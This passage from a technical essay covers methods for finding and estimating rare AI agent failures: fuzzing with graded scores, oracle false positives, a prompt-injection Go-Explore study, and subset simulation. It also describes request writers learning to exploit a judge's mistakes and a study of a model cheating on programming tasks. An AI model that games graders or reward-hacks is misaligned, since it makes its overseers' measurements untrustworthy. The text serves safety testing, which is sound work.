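| It plans a deletion, asks, and calls the tool | +1, +1, −2 | 0 |
| It does the same without asking | +1, +1, −2 | 0 |

This extra reward provides no information to a search that uses only the totals. The oracle still gives 1 for the last test and 0 for the others, so the search again has only a binary signal.

This applies to every searcher that gives a test one overall score, including SEFZ's store of requests, its bandit, and standard GRPO. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so a constant added to every reward cancels out. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount d to 1, but lowering it would not help, because the discounted terms would still sum to −Φ(s₀).

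The terms can help a searcher that learns during a test, such as a solver that controls a simulated pedestrian at every time step, by changing its initial estimates of future reward. Many learning algorithms keep such an estimate for each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proves that adding potential-based rewards has the same effect as raising the initial estimates for each state by its potential and then learning without the extra rewards. The proof covers Q-learning, a standard algorithm of this kind, with any method of choosing actions that depends only on the differences between their estimates.

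The potential therefore acts as a first guess about which states are promising. The learner heads for those states at first, and experience gradually corrects the guess. Klassen notes that an ideal potential would equal the true value of each state, which would make learning easy. But according to Wiewiora, if the learner's initial estimates are too low, the time it needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

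End-of-test proximity scores, such as SEFZ's milestone score and the distance penalty in adaptive stress testing, instead reward the searcher for the point a test has reached when it ends. In the derivation, they keep a non-zero Φ(s_N), the term that Grześ sets to zero. All of their guidance comes from that term, so they change the objective. A whole-test search cannot have both the theorem's guarantee and useful guidance, because guidance requires giving different totals to two tests that both end without a failure.

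How much partial credit misleads a search depends on what the search maximises. If it keeps the best individual tests, partial credit does not harm the final ranking as long as every confirmed failure scores higher than every near miss. If it maximises an average, an input that always comes close to failing can outscore one that sometimes fails, as with inputs A and B. A tester who reports only failures confirmed by the oracle will not reach a false conclusion in either case, but the search may spend most of its tests on the wrong input.

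The theorem also compares only tests that start from the same state. In a fuzzer, each test begins with a different request, and a tester might give risky-looking requests a high starting potential. The extra rewards would then sum to −Φ(s₀), which is lowest for the riskiest-looking requests, so the search would move away from them. To prevent this, every request needs the same starting potential.

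### Judges that credit failures that did not happen

Even when a score guides the search toward the target failure, the search still needs an oracle to identify that failure. When failures are rare, even an accurate oracle can produce mostly false findings. If it wrongly reports a failure in 1 out of 200 safe tests, then in 8,000 random tests of the office agent it would report about 40 false failures and one real one.

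A search compounds an oracle's errors because it builds on what the oracle has rewarded. If a judge wrongly rewards a request, the search stores it, and the judge may well wrongly reward its rewrites too. A request writer trained by reinforcement learning can learn to produce mainly requests that exploit the judge's mistakes. False findings can also draw effort away from real targets. In SEFZ, if a rule's best score were 1/3, a false violation would cut the rule's weight in the choice of requests to a third of its previous value, even though the agent had never broken the rule.

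In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, manual review showed that a judge had credited wins that had not occurred.

The *Large Empirical Case Study* counts a finding as a *verified attack* only if it shows a causal chain in which the agent read an instruction from an untrusted source, immediately carried out a dangerous operation, and the operation succeeded. The study estimates that 70% to 90% of its findings were false positives. In one of its more productive runs, 5 of 26 findings passed the stricter check.

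### Did reward bonuses harm the Go-Explore search?

The same study concludes that reward shaping "consistently harms" the search. Its reward function gave 10 points for a new situation, 5 for each detector triggered, 10 for progress towards secret data and 20 for getting past a defence. A verified attack earned 100 points, and severe results earned a further 75 or 150. The main comparisons used a single seed (42) and 90 seconds per run.

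| Description of situations | Bonuses | Findings | Verified attacks | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | no | 16 | 0 | 84 |
| Detailed | yes | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Simple | no | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Simple | yes | 18 | 0 | 136 |

The study interprets the first pair as a collapse of exploration and the second as an increase in false positives. But the effects go in opposite directions and almost cancel out. The two runs without bonuses produced 18 findings in total, and the two with bonuses produced 19. The number of verified attacks did not change in either pair.

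The drop from 16 to 1 is also well within the variation between seeds. Without bonuses, the detailed description produced 16, 0, 1, 4 and 2 findings on the five seeds. The reported mean is 4.6 and the reported standard deviation is 6.0, so a result of 1 is only 0.6 standard deviations below the mean. Two of the five runs without bonuses had one finding or none. The comparison happened to use the seed with by far the highest count, so almost any second run would have looked much worse.

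The seed apparently does not determine the result, so using the same seed for both versions does not rule out chance differences between them. A separate experiment that seems to have used the same detailed description, seed and time limit produced 4 findings instead of 16. With seed 42, the simple description without bonuses produced 14 findings in 60 seconds, 2 in 90 seconds and none in 180 seconds. The 18 findings with bonuses are the highest of these counts, but single runs that vary this much cannot establish that the bonuses caused the increase.

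The study does not establish whether the searches ever received the large bonuses. It describes the bonus in the detailed setting as 100 to 250 points, which matches 100 for a verified attack plus up to 150 for severity. If the severity points required a verified attack, no run in the table earned any of this bonus, because none had a verified attack. The differences would then have to come from chance or from the smaller rewards. If unverified findings could earn severity points, the bonuses rewarded false alarms and may well have encouraged more of them.

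The study reports two further results against bonuses. A 60-second run with bonuses, one of three runs in a combined search, had two findings and no verified attacks. A run that combined bonuses with the detailed description and specially chosen prompts had no findings and made no tool calls. The study suggests several causes, such as an archive full of shallow situations, but did not record enough to test them. Three runs without bonuses, including the 180-second one, also made no tool calls. The run with five verified attacks used an "enhanced" searcher, but the study doesn't specify whether the enhancements included bonuses. If they did, that run would be the best evidence in favour of bonuses, even though the study rejects them.

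These results give a tester a reason not to assume that bonuses help, but they do not show that shaping consistently does harm. The study describes its single-seed results as uncertain. A proper comparison would not have taken long. If both versions had a standard deviation of 6, about 44 runs of each would give an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 4.6 findings to 1. At 90 seconds per run, those runs would take a little over two hours. Comparing verified attacks would probably take longer because they are rarer.

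### Safeguards

A search can use a lenient score for guidance as long as the tester uses a separate, stricter oracle to decide what to report. For the office agent, the strict oracle could check that confirmation was missing, that a file existed before the test and was gone afterwards, and that the agent's own action removed it. The tester should publish both the number of findings and the number that passed the strict oracle. If only the number of findings grows during a search, the search is probably learning to exploit the judge.

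The strict oracle can be wrong too, so a person needs to read some of the traces. With a handful of findings, the tester can read them all. With hundreds, the tester can read a random sample. If all 30 findings in a sample of 30 hold up, the overall share of false findings is below about 10% at 95% confidence. The highest-scoring tests that did not count as failures are also worth reading. Some may be real failures that the oracle missed, and if most of them share a trick that has nothing to do with the target failure, the score is misleading. If the tester is comparing two versions of a search, the person reading the traces should not know which version produced each one.

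Any comparison between searches also needs several seeds, chosen in advance, with every result reported. The *Large Empirical Case Study* suggests that averages settle after three or four seeds in its setup, but warns that this is based on a single ordering of the seeds. Its running average for the detailed description goes from 16 to 8, 5.7, 5.3 and 4.6, which looks like convergence. If seed 42 had come last instead of first, the average would have been 1.75 after four seeds and then jumped to 4.6. When results are this uneven, the tester should look at the individual runs as well as the average, because one exceptional run can account for most of the difference.

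To find out whether the graded score helps, the tester needs to run the same search with a binary score as a control. The control sets every score short of a confirmed failure to 0 and keeps the same starting requests, rewriting model and number of agent sessions. The tester should compare the two versions on confirmed failures, because the graded version will do better on its own score. If the control finds failures just as quickly, the graded score doesn't help and only adds more ways to game the search.

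When the target failure is very rare, both versions of the search may find nothing. The tester can then compare them on a copy of the agent with a planted fault, such as skipping the confirmation question only under a particular combination of conditions. By adding or removing conditions, the tester can make the fault rare enough to be hard for the graded search to find but common enough for the control to find it sometimes. A score that helps find the planted fault may still mislead the search for a real one, especially if the same person designed the score and the planted fault.

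## Using graded scores to estimate how often a failure occurs

Once a search has found an unconfirmed deletion, the office agent's developer will want to know how often users will encounter one. The search's success rate doesn't measure this, because the search changed which requests the agent received.

Suppose 1% of users' requests mention a deadline, and the agent deletes without asking in 1 out of 200 of those. For the other 99%, it does so once in 13,200. Together, these give the rate in the running example:

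0.01 × 1/200 + 0.99 × 1/13,200 = 1/8,000.

A search that adds a deadline to half of its requests would produce a failure about once in 394 tests, 20 times as often as users would see one. The tester could correct for this by measuring the failure rate with and without a deadline and weighting each rate by its share of real use. This works for two groups with known shares, but nobody knows how often users would send the requests that an adaptive search ends up with.

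Test sets made of deliberately difficult prompts have a milder form of the same problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) instead samples real conversations and has the new model write the responses. The resulting rates were more accurate than those from difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories of disallowed content, but this is weak evidence because chance alone would produce a result at least that good one time in four. Compared with the simpler method of using the previous rate of misbehaviour as the estimate, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but not on average.

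### What a run of clean tests shows

If a tester draws requests at random from real use, even a run without failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If the failure rate is p, all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n tests with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

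After 1,000 tests without a failure, the office agent's failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 333, which is 24 times its true value. The tests have to be independent, so 100 requests run ten times each do not count as 1,000 tests. The rule also doesn't apply to a guided search, whose tests may all have used requests like "Delete notes.txt" that never lead to a failure.

If some tests fail, the share of failures estimates p, with a relative standard error of about 1/√(np). For 3,000 tests of the office agent, this error is about 163%. The most likely result is no failures, with a probability of 69%. A single failure would give an estimate of 1 in 3,000, which is nearly three times the true rate.

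### Subset simulation

*Subset simulation*, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in 2001 for engineering problems, uses a graded score to reduce this error. It splits one small probability into a product of larger ones:

P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(failure | F₂).

For the office agent, F₁ could be the event that it plans a deletion, and F₂ the event that it also calls the deletion tool on a real file. With 1,000 tests at each level, an estimate might go as follows.

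1. The program draws 1,000 requests at random from ordinary use and runs them. In 46 of the sessions, the agent plans a deletion, a share of 0.046.
2. The program uses those 46 to build a new population of 1,000 in which the agent always plans a deletion. It makes a small change to a kept request and runs the result. If the agent still plans a deletion, the new request can join the population. If not, the program counts the old one again.
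3. In 55 sessions of this second population, the agent calls the deletion tool, a share of 0.055. The program builds a third population from those 55 in the same way.
4. In 51 sessions of the third population, the agent deletes without asking, a share of 0.051.

The estimate is 0.046 × 0.055 × 0.051, or about 1 in 7,750.

Subset simulation resembles SEFZ's cycle of storing and rewriting requests, but it has a different rule for keeping rewrites. A search keeps whatever scores best, while subset simulation has to sample from all requests that reach the current level, in the proportions in which they occur in real use. It usually does this by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which compares how common the new and old requests are. If the new one is half as common, the program accepts it half the time, provided that the rewriting method is equally likely to make the opposite change. The tester therefore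 needs to know how likely each request is in real use, or at least the ratio of the two requests' probabilities.

The gain in accuracy can be large. A level with N independent tests and a conditional probability p adds (1 − p)/(Np) to the squared relative error. For 1,000 tests and a probability of 1 in 20, this is 0.019. Three such levels add up to 0.057, which gives a relative error of about 24%. Direct sampling with the same 3,000 tests has a relative error of about 163% and would need about 140,000 tests to reach 24%.

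The 24% error assumes independent samples, but samples grown from the same 50 requests are not independent. If the 1,000 tests at each of the later two levels are equivalent to only 200 independent tests, the error rises to about 46%. The error also depends on q, the chance that a rewrite keeps the stage its parent reached. At q = 1/20, 950 rewrites produce only about 48 new members, and the rest of the population consists of repeats.

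*Multilevel splitting* is a closely related method in which the tester instead copies a session when the agent has planned a deletion and lets each copy continue separately. The request stays the same, so the tester does not need to know how common a rewritten request would be. But copying helps little if the outcome depends mainly on the request. Suppose only 1 in 20 of the requests that lead to a plan can lead to a tool call. Fifty kept sessions would then include about two or three such requests, however many copies the tester makes.

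With a finer score, the program can choose the levels itself. It typically sets each level at the score that the top tenth of the population reaches, so each completed level multiplies the estimate by 0.1. This is unreliable when many tests have the same score. Nearly all tests of the office agent get 1/3 from SEFZ's milestone score, so the program sets the level at 1/3. Almost every test reaches that level, but the program still multiplies by 0.1, which makes the estimate about ten times too low.

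The tester can avoid this by using the share that actually passed, but the plateau still makes the estimate less accurate. The chance of moving from 1/3 to 2/3 is only 1 in 400. Even with 2,000 tests on that step and 1,000 on the last one, the ideal error is about 47%, roughly twice the error with three separate stages.

### Estimates for twelve language models

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied subset simulation to ten open-weight models and two commercial ones. Their tool, RARETRAP, estimates how often a prompt causes behaviour that wastes computing time. One such behaviour is an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, and its severity score is the number of tokens. The other is an answer that repeats itself. To score it, the tool calculates the share of distinct sequences among the answer's two-item, three-item and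 four-item sequences, then subtracts the product of these three shares from 1. The answer counts as a failure if this score reaches 0.99.

RARETRAP needs prompts with known probabilities, so it generates them from random numbers. It draws 200 numbers from a normal distribution, and a fixed formula turns them into 40 points in the embedding space of a small language model, where every token has a position. The prompt consists of the token nearest to each point. The program can then change the numbers slightly to get a related prompt, and it can calculate how likely each set of numbers is. The procedure does not ensure that the 40 tokens form a sentence.

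The program starts with 200 prompts. If at least 20 of them lead to the behaviour, it reports that share and stops. Otherwise it expands this first population to 1,000 prompts and begins setting levels, each of which takes another 900 tests. For GPT-OSS-20B, the top tenth of prompts in the first population produced answers of at least 1,425 tokens. In the population built from those prompts, 18.2% of answers reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.182, or 1.8%.

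The table gives some of the estimates for answers of at least 20,000 tokens.

| Model tested | Model whose tokens make up the prompts | Estimated probability | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Itself | 100% | 200 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | Itself | 54.5% | 200 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.93% | 2,800 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.39% | 2,800 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3% | 1,900 |
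| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.034% | 3,700 |

Eshra and colleagues advertise estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. That figure is for behaviour that at least one prompt in ten produced, as happened in 16 of the 40 combinations they tried with open-weight models, and those 16 estimates come from direct sampling. Subset simulation helps with all the others, which took between 1,900 and 3,700 tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3,700 direct tests would have had a relative error of about 90%, while the ideal error of subset simulation with these levels is about 17%.

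The paper checks the method by running it five times on each of four combinations and comparing the results with direct sampling. In all four, the average of the five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. The paper does not claim this accuracy for much rarer behaviour, and it acknowledges that RARETRAP does not correct for tied scores.

Eshra and colleagues describe their results as controlled reference measures. The probabilities do not estimate how often users will see these failures, because users do not write prompts this way. The probabilities also depend heavily on the model that supplies the tokens. When Eshra and colleagues replaced Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2's own tokens with those of Qwen3-0.6B, the estimate fell by a factor of about 59. A developer could use these measures to compare two models on the same prompts, or one model before and after a repair.

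The final population also provides examples to study. In nearly every GPT-5.4 answer that reached the token limit, hidden reasoning had used all the tokens, so the user would have received no visible text.

### Learning the score from examples

Unlike an answer's length, how close a response came to being a jailbreak has no obvious measure. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead learn a score from labelled examples. They look for an encoder (a model that turns each input into a list of numbers) that places known failures and known safe cases in different areas. A formula they call a ruler then scores new inputs by their position, for example by how near they are to the centre of the known failures.

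The first test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A failure was a small random change to an image that made a classifier give a different answer. Testing a million random changes per image gave an average failure rate of 0.403%. The five best graded scores produced averages of 0.402% or 0.403%. Ordinary subset simulation produced 0.964%, 2.4 times the rate from random testing, and its average error was 400 to 500 times larger than that of the five best scores.

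Wang and colleagues attribute the overestimate to a threshold that made the ordinary method count too many cases as failures. Much of the gap may therefore be due to that one threshold, and a method with a better one might have come much closer to the reference without any learning. Failures were also common enough, at an average rate of about 1 in 250, to measure by direct sampling, which is how Wang and colleagues obtained the reference.

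For language models, Wang and colleagues used conversations in which one model tries to jailbreak another over 20 turns. They represented each response by the judge model's internal values, and the best graded score was the response's position along the direction in which those values varied most. The estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average. But the references also came from limited samples, and their intervals had an average half-width of 27.9%. The estimates therefore agree with the references well within the references' uncertainty, as Wang and colleagues say, but may differ from the true rates by more than 2.6%.

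The method of correcting the score makes the agreement less surprising. A high ruler score (A) is not the same as a jailbreak (T), so they multiply the estimated P(A) by

C = P(T | A) / P(A | T).

By Bayes' rule, C equals P(T)/P(A). A tester who can measure C on labelled data from the right distribution could therefore calculate the jailbreak rate directly from the same data. The correction also did not carry over to a different style of attack. The error was about 42% with the old value of C and fell to 2.93% only after C was remeasured.

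The failures were rare only because Wang and colleagues assumed that few users are attackers. On any given turn, 5% to 25% of the attacks succeeded, and the researchers multiplied these rates by the assumed share of attackers among all users. With 1 attacker in 1,000 users, the lowest rate becomes 1 in 20,000.

They also prove that, if the estimate at each level is not too high on average, the final estimate is 20 or more times the true probability for the chosen levels at most 5% of the time. This does not limit how far the estimate can fall below the true probability, and underestimating is usually the more dangerous error in safety testing.

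### Levels that miss a way to fail

Suppose the office agent deletes files without asking in two ways. It uses the deletion tool in 1 request out of 80,000 and runs a clean-up script in 1 out of about 8,900, which together make up the total of 1 in 8,000. If one of the levels requires a call to the deletion tool, the program discards every session that uses the script, and the estimate is near 1 in 80,000, ten times too low. Repeating the run does not expose the mistake, because every run discards the script sessions.

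The same faulty milestone does less harm in a search than in an estimate. It may stop the search from finding the script route, but the failures the search does find are still real. In an estimate, every missing route lowers the failure rate that the tester reports.

A route to failure can also disappear by chance, even if the levels allow that route. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) demonstrates this with a system that depends on two independent standard normal variables, x and y. The system fails when x reaches 4 or y reaches 5. The x failures occur about 3.2 times in 100,000, and the y failures are about 110 times rarer.

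The score improves slowly as x rises to 3.5, but quickly as y rises to 2, so a test with x = 3.5, which is almost a failure, scores no better than a test with y = 1.8, which is still far from failing. This makes the score misleading at the early levels, where subset simulation usually keeps the tests with high y and loses those with high x. A run that ends up with only failures from high y gives an estimated rate of about 3 in 10 million.

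In 10,000 runs with 500 tests per level, most estimates were far too low. The average was still 3.23 in 100,000, very close to the reference value of 3.19, because a minority were much too high. A tester who runs the method once is therefore likely to get a severe underestimate.

To fix this, Kanjilal and Bect divide the inputs into bins by direction and give each bin its own threshold. Each bin then keeps its highest-scoring tests, even if another bin has higher scores. The table converts their root-mean-square error from a logarithmic scale to a multiplicative factor.

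| Method | Average tests per run | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subset simulation | 4,527 | a factor of 78 |
| Two bins that separate x failures from y failures | 4,816 | a factor of 3.2 |
| Two badly placed bins | 5,093 | a factor of 76 |

The badly placed bins put the x failures together with half of the y failures, so tests with high y still crowded out the others. Binning works only if the tester has some idea where the different failures lie. For the office agent, the bins could be the ways it can remove a file, such as the deletion tool, a script or a synchronisation command.

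Losing a route does not always bias the estimate. In another example with four equally likely kinds of failure, ordinary subset simulation lost some of them but did not underestimate the total. The four are symmetrical, so the same share of tests passes each level whichever kind the program follows. Using the bins preserved all four kinds but made the estimates slightly less accurate, because each threshold depended on fewer tests.

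Importance sampling, which reweights samples from a proposal distribution as in the derivation of the propensity bound, can similarly miss some kinds of failure. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, explain that a method with only one proposal can move that proposal towards the best sample found so far until it covers only one kind of failure. They instead use several proposals at once and calculate each sample's weight using the whole mixture.

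The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate how often a language model would cheat on programming tasks at a stage of training when cheating was still rare. The researchers trained a copy of the model to cheat, took the opening words of the copy's reasoning, and let the original model continue from there. They then weighted the results by how likely the original was to write those opening words. At the earliest checkpoint, this method greatly underestimated the rate, giving 3 in a billion when direct sampling found 2.9 in 10,000.

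The openings came from reasoning about how to cheat, but most early cheating did not begin that way. At one early checkpoint, 35 of 56 successful cheats had no words related to cheating in their reasoning, and the model had apparently reached them by accident. The sampling method concentrated on deliberate cheating and missed this more common kind. The trend in the estimates correctly predicted which kinds of cheating would become common, but the task was easy because it mostly required distinguishing a model trained to cheat from models that were not.

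### Choosing between estimates that err in different directions

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares four methods for estimating how often a random input makes a particular token a model's top choice for the next token. The models were small, with one, two or four layers. The chosen tokens were the top choice for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Parulekar and Liu calculated the reference rates from 4.3 billion random inputs.

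Two methods that search through possible inputs often found no example of the rarest tokens and gave an estimate of zero. A third method, which splits the model's internal activations into parts and recombines them as if they were independent, avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method applies multilevel splitting to the activations, using a score that measures how far the target token is behind its strongest competitor. Its estimates were less biased but varied more from token to token.

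The best method depended on the cost of each kind of error. Squared error on a logarithmic scale treats an estimate that is ten times too high and one that is ten times too low as equally bad. The Itakura–Saito loss does not. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

If the true rate is 1 in 8,000, the Itakura–Saito loss is 1.4 for an estimate of 1 in 800 and 6.7 for an estimate of 1 in 80,000. Multilevel splitting had a lower logarithmic error than the recombination method at all three model sizes, but the recombination method did better on the Itakura–Saito loss because it overestimated the rate, which this loss penalizes less than underestimating. A tester deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer the recombination method, while one with few people to investigate alarms might prefer multilevel splitting.

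Both measures become infinite when an estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. It is also *proper*, meaning that reporting one's honest estimate minimizes the expected loss.

Some reference estimates remained uncertain even with billions of samples. For a probability of one in a billion, the reference estimate is based on about four occurrences and has a relative standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu also warn that their results may not hold for larger models or natural prompts.

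### Forecasts from the riskiest requests

Jones and colleagues instead estimate the failure probability of the worst request that users are likely to send. They give each request an *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the target failure if the model answers it many times.

Their method looks at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of requests. For a request with elicitation probability p, they calculate

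ψ = −log(−log p).

Among the riskiest requests, the graded score ψ rises approximately in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in an evaluation and extend it to the number of requests in the deployment.

Suppose that in 1,000 requests to the office agent, the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁴ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶. The tenth highest represents the worst request in 100, so going from 100 requests to 1,000 shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line in ψ means that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests.

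| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for these requests, the method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a single curve to all the requests.

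These tests mostly used the likelihood of one fixed response. Covering every wording required sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests, or a million answers in total. At one minute per session, the office agent would need nearly two years to produce that many.

The forecasts also assume that evaluation and deployment requests come from the same distribution. If the evaluation contains only requests to tidy folders, the fitted line does not cover requests to free up disk space. Because the fit uses only ten values, a different sample of requests can change the forecast considerably.

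A tester can also use the forecasts to decide how to spend a search budget. Jones and colleagues compared two models that write test requests, a cheap one and a better one that costs 10 to 100 times as much. They used a small sample of each model's requests to forecast which model would find the riskier request for the same money. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.
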